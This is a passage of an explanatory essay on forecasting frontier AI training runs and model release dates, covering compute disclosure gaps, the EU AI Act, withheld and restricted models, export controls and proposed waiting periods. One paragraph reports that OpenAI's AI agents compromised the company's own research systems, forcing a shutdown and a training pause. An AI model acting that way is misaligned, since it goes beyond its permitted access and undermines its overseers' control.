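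These uncertainties multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new site has a 60% chance of being used mainly for training. If it is, there is a 50% chance that the lab devotes most of it to one large run. If that happens too, there is a 70% chance that the run starts within six months and finishes without a restart. The chance of all three is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

A forecaster with those beliefs should assign only about a one-in-five chance to the simple sequence in which a cluster opens and a record training run soon follows. A lab's statement that a particular run has started at a particular site would raise that probability most, but labs seldom make such statements.

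### Why forecasts of runs are hard to score

Forecasts of when data centres will open can be checked against the actual buildings, but much of the outcome data for training runs is missing, especially for the newest and largest models.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. All 35 open-weight models had a training compute estimate. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had none, including every closed model in the sample released in 2026. Costa chose the systems partly for their importance, so these proportions don't describe all models. But the closed models include most of those relevant to forecasting a record training run.

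Information about run length is also scarce. The student who tested the run-length model could use only 95 of 746 runs, mostly because the others did not record how long training took. Epoch AI's trend is based on 38 models since 2020.

Costa warns that whether a lab discloses its computation depends on the company, the date and whether it publishes the weights, so the gaps in the data are not random. If labs have become more secretive about their longest runs, a trend fitted to the disclosed runs will understate how long runs now take, and adding more old models to the data won't correct this.

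Missing data can also make a good forecaster score badly. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 90% chance that a closed model will pass a computation threshold by a certain date. If a public estimate appears in only 8 of 27 such cases, the question will resolve "yes" about 27% of the time. The forecaster has to predict both the run and its disclosure, and the score doesn't show which prediction was wrong.

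Regulators in the European Union should have better information, because Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will.

This could give the Commission a fairly precise start date. A run that performs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days passes 10²⁵ FLOP on its fourth day, so the notice would be due less than three weeks after training began. If the company knew in advance how large the run would be, the notice could be due before the run started.

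The public gets much less information. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models officially classed as a systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but the list doesn't have to include the dates when training started or ended. Companies must also document the computation and time they used for training, but they only have to give those records to authorities that request them. The Commission could therefore check a forecast of when a run began, but the forecaster might never find out whether it was right.

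## Whether a trained model's release date can be forecast

Releases are public, so forecasts of them are easy to check. The date of a lab's next release, whatever the model, is also fairly predictable. The release date of a particular trained model is much harder to predict, and some trained models are never released.

### Why releases look predictable

Leading labs release models so often that a forecaster can learn something from the spacing alone. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how AI models perform without writing out their reasoning, dates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to May 2025, Opus 4.1 to August, Opus 4.5 to November and Opus 4.6 to February 2026. A forecaster who assumed in August 2025 that the latest three-month gap would keep repeating would have predicted the right month for the next two models. Anthropic then sped up, so the forecaster would have predicted Opus 4.7 for May, a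 month too late, and Opus 4.8 for August, at least two months too late.

Releases are even more frequent across the industry as a whole. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis counted at least one new coding model or update from a major lab in every week of a three-month period. A forecaster could have fairly safely predicted another release the following week, but not which lab it would come from.

Competition gives labs a reason to release a finished model quickly. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

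Rivals can also catch up sooner than the leader expects. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and Epoch AI notes that sceptics considered it equal to Mythos on a range of security tests. On 22 June OpenAI updated a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

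If those scores are a fair comparison, Anthropic's earliest date was more than three months too late. OpenAI offered the less restricted versions only to vetted security specialists, so Anthropic could still defend its estimate by arguing that "release" means release to everyone.

### The gap between training and release

GPT-4 is the best-known example of a long wait between training and release. The *GPT-4 System Card* states that the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it seven months later, in March 2023. August probably marks the end of pretraining, since OpenAI kept improving the model in the meantime. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a longer wait for Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024.

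Labs seldom publish when a newer model finished training. A rough substitute is the date when outside testers first received a version of it. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these dates with an AI model's help and spot-checked the results. For Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, Anthropic has published the date when its staff began using it widely.

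| Model | Starting point | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Outside testers, early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| GPT-5 | Outside testers, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Outside testers, 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Outside testers, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
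| Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside testers, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, selected partners only | 42 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Outside testers, 2 April 2026 | Later in April 2026 | Less than 4 weeks |

The table's starting points differ, so it can't show exactly how much the wait has shrunk. But OpenAI also began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. For most of the recent models, the time from first involving outsiders to release was four weeks or less.

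The gap between the end of pretraining and release is longer, because labs tune a model before they give it to testers. According to reports in March 2026, OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud, which SemiAnalysis connects with GPT-5.5, released in April. If they are the same model, the gap was probably a month or more, but outsiders don't know exactly when pretraining ended. Epoch AI describes the usual delay between the end of training and a public announcement only as "weeks or months".

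A forecaster who learned that testers had just received a new Claude model could have predicted its release to within a week or two. But labs usually don't reveal when testers received a model until they publish its technical report at release, when the forecast is no longer useful. The table also leaves out most of the longest waits and most models that never came out, because a lab that abandons a model has little reason to publish a report on it.

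### Models that come out under another name or not at all

In 2024 the press expected an OpenAI model codenamed Orion to become GPT-5. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and released a different model as GPT-5 that August. A forecaster in 2024 could have treated the releases of Orion and GPT-5 as the same event, but they happened six months apart.

*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) records that on 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one called Behemoth. Meta later shelved Behemoth and never released it. Anthropic never released a model called Opus 3.5 either, though Amodei was still discussing it in 2024.

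An unreleased model can still be useful to its maker. Behemoth, for example, was a "teacher", a large model whose answers help train smaller ones. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher expected labs to train large models, keep them private because they are expensive to run and easy for rivals to copy, and sell cheaper models trained from them. If that becomes common, the models produced by the largest training runs will often have no release date of their own.

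*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also points out that a company may use a model only internally for the model's whole lifetime. Nobody knows how often this happens, so a forecaster has to guess the chance that a finished model will never be released.

### Limited, withdrawn and interrupted releases

Anthropic gave around 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview instead of making it generally available, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems by itself. A forecaster who knew that training was going well could easily have wrongly predicted a general release, since the model's unusual ability was the reason Anthropic held it back.

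In June, Anthropic released the next model in two forms. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that vetted partners got Mythos 5, and that the public got Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic used both names again in November for version 5.2. It still warns on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that making models this capable generally available carries risks.

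The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control order, and Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and that Anthropic began restoring access the next day. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, which delayed its full public launch.

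The order would have been hard to predict from the models' abilities. While Anthropic's models were unavailable, OpenAI went ahead with its update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, even though the update scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the same security test. Axios could not find out why the government had treated the two companies differently, and neither OpenAI nor the White House answered its questions.

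Later government interventions may be less sudden. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of future models too. Forecasters now have to allow for the government's view of each model, but at least some disagreements should come up before launch.

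An accident inside a lab can also interrupt the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July the company's AI agents compromised its research systems. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it further restricted a model called Astra after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

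The pause seems to have had little effect on the release date. GPT-6 Astra was in public use by 12 September, when a US senator demanded its removal, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). If Astra was one of the paused models, less than eight weeks passed between the start of the pause and Astra's release.

The restrictions may even have helped other models. In the week after 7 August, OpenAI cut the computing power for Astra-class models by a further 59% in the training work it measured, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that cut. Delaying one model can therefore bring another forward, and an outsider who tracked only how busy the chips were would not notice either change.

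### How wording decides whether a forecast came true

The history of Mythos gives a different answer to each of several reasonable questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When will Anthropic's staff have wide access to Mythos Preview? | 24 February 2026 |
| When will selected outside organisations get it? | 7 April 2026 |
| When will the public get a model of this class? | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 |
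| When will the public have had such a model for a month without a break? | End of July 2026 at the earliest |

The answers are more than five months apart, though nobody disputes the facts. Amodei treats Mythos Preview and Fable 5 as one model when he describes Anthropic as holding Mythos back from February to June. A strict judge would treat them as two, because Fable 5 is based on a newer, slightly more capable model.

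A question also has to specify who must be able to use the model. The June order barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models. If a later order did the same but the company kept serving Americans, it could be unclear whether the model counted as "available to the public."

An open-weight model, which anyone can download, can have more than one release date. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and made it available on its own servers that day, but published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the first access through the developer's servers, the publication of the weights, and the date when a particular group of users can run it. The last can come much later for users who lack the hardware, as Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running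 Kimi K3.

### Goals that a lab sets and judges itself

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals, an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It now gives March 2028 as the date for an automated researcher.

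OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the system against it and published the result.

There is published evidence that OpenAI met its goal, but it isn't conclusive. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with working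 "under human direction", but if "automated" means "without help", OpenAI missed the goal.

Two forecasters who agreed about the technology could have given very different probabilities in October 2025 if they were answering different questions. OpenAI did announce success by the end of September 2026, but there is not enough public evidence to tell whether an independent panel would find that the system could complete most three-day research tasks unaided.

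The same problem will affect the 2028 goal. Harvey describes the goal as an AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously, while OpenAI now describes a researcher that "can work under human supervision". A less demanding definition would let OpenAI declare success earlier. OpenAI might also decide to slow down, since its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he hopes the industry will do so (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

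An outside evaluator would help forecasters if the lab let it publish enough of its findings. The evaluation group METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Tech Trenches. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A lab may build an automated researcher without releasing it to the public. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected labs to keep such models internal and 20% expected a public release. Forecasters should therefore estimate whether such a system will exist by March 2028 separately from whether anyone outside the company will have access to it.

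### Adding up the uncertainty

The uncertainty about a release date includes that of every earlier stage that hasn't finished. Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster expects a lab to start a training run in July 2027, train for five months, and release the model five months after that. The expected release date is May 2028.

Suppose also that the standard deviation is 3 months for the start of the run, 2 months for its length and 3 months for the gap before release. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the release date is

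√(3² + 2² + 3²) = √22 ≈ 4.7 months

Adding the three errors gives a combined error of 8 months, which is correct only if all the stages always run early or late together. If the correlation between each pair of stages is 0.3, perhaps because the same staff shortage affects all of them, the combined error is 5.9 months.

If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the average. With independent errors, that is 6 months each way, so the range runs from November 2027 to November 2028. A more realistic range would extend further on the late side.

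So far the calculation assumes that the lab will release the model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it never does. The chance of a release by a given date is then

0.9 × (chance of a release by that date, if there is one)

The chance that the model will have been released by November 2028 is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. It keeps rising after that but never passes 90%. The median release date moves about three weeks later. The range is affected more, because its chance of containing the release date falls from 80% to 72%. To get back to 80%, the forecaster has to widen the range from 12 months to 15.

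Knowing the exact gap between the end of training and release would reduce the standard deviation of the forecast only from 4.7 to 3.6 months, because the start and length of the run would still be uncertain. Learning that the run has finished helps more, because only the gap is then uncertain. For a model that is eventually released, the 80% range shrinks from 12 months to under 8, or to about two and a half months if recent releases justify a standard deviation of 1 month for the gap instead of 3.

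### How new rules could change release dates

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in the proposed law for frontier AI companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) explains that a company would have to wait that long before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The company could still release the model to the public during that time, so a forecaster should not add 60 to 90 days to the gap between training and release.

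The wait could delay the model after that one if the lab had been relying on the new model to help develop it. But the wait would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones, and labs could still use those models for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Many of the updates that labs now release every few months might not require a wait.

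A fixed wait delays a release without making its date much less predictable. In the example above, suppose the rule delays the model by the whole waiting period, which is equally likely to be any length from 60 to 90 days. The expected release date becomes two and a half months later, but its standard deviation hardly changes, because the standard deviation of the wait is only about 9 days.

Amodei would also let a qualified agency extend the wait, which matters more for forecasting. A 20% chance of a six-month extension would raise the standard deviation from 4.7 to about 5.3 months. The agency could set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that the essay gives no values for these thresholds. Until an agency publishes some, a forecaster would have to assign a higher chance to no release.

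Other parts of the proposal could make release dates easier to forecast. If regulators published the dates of the risk assessments required at the start of training, outsiders would know when a run had started. A fixed period for outside testing would also help. Under the EU's code of practice for AI companies, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to miclchen, but the UK's AI Security Institute had only three working days with Opus 4.6. If labs kept to a published 20-business-day minimum and announced when testing began, customers would know about a month ahead that a release was possible.

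Voluntary measures are harder to use in a forecast because the company can change them. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay to its next pretraining run if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches describes this as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse, so a forecaster can watch for that improvement but has no date for it.

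Tech Trenches also complains that no outsider saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. There is some earlier record of the decision, because Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it was delaying a run by more than a month. But outsiders can't measure the delay without the original schedule.

Some critics want much longer delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and says many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A forecaster who gives either proposal even a small chance of becoming law has to extend the late end of the range by years for every US lab at once. Competition would not shorten those delays, because no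 US lab could gain by releasing first.
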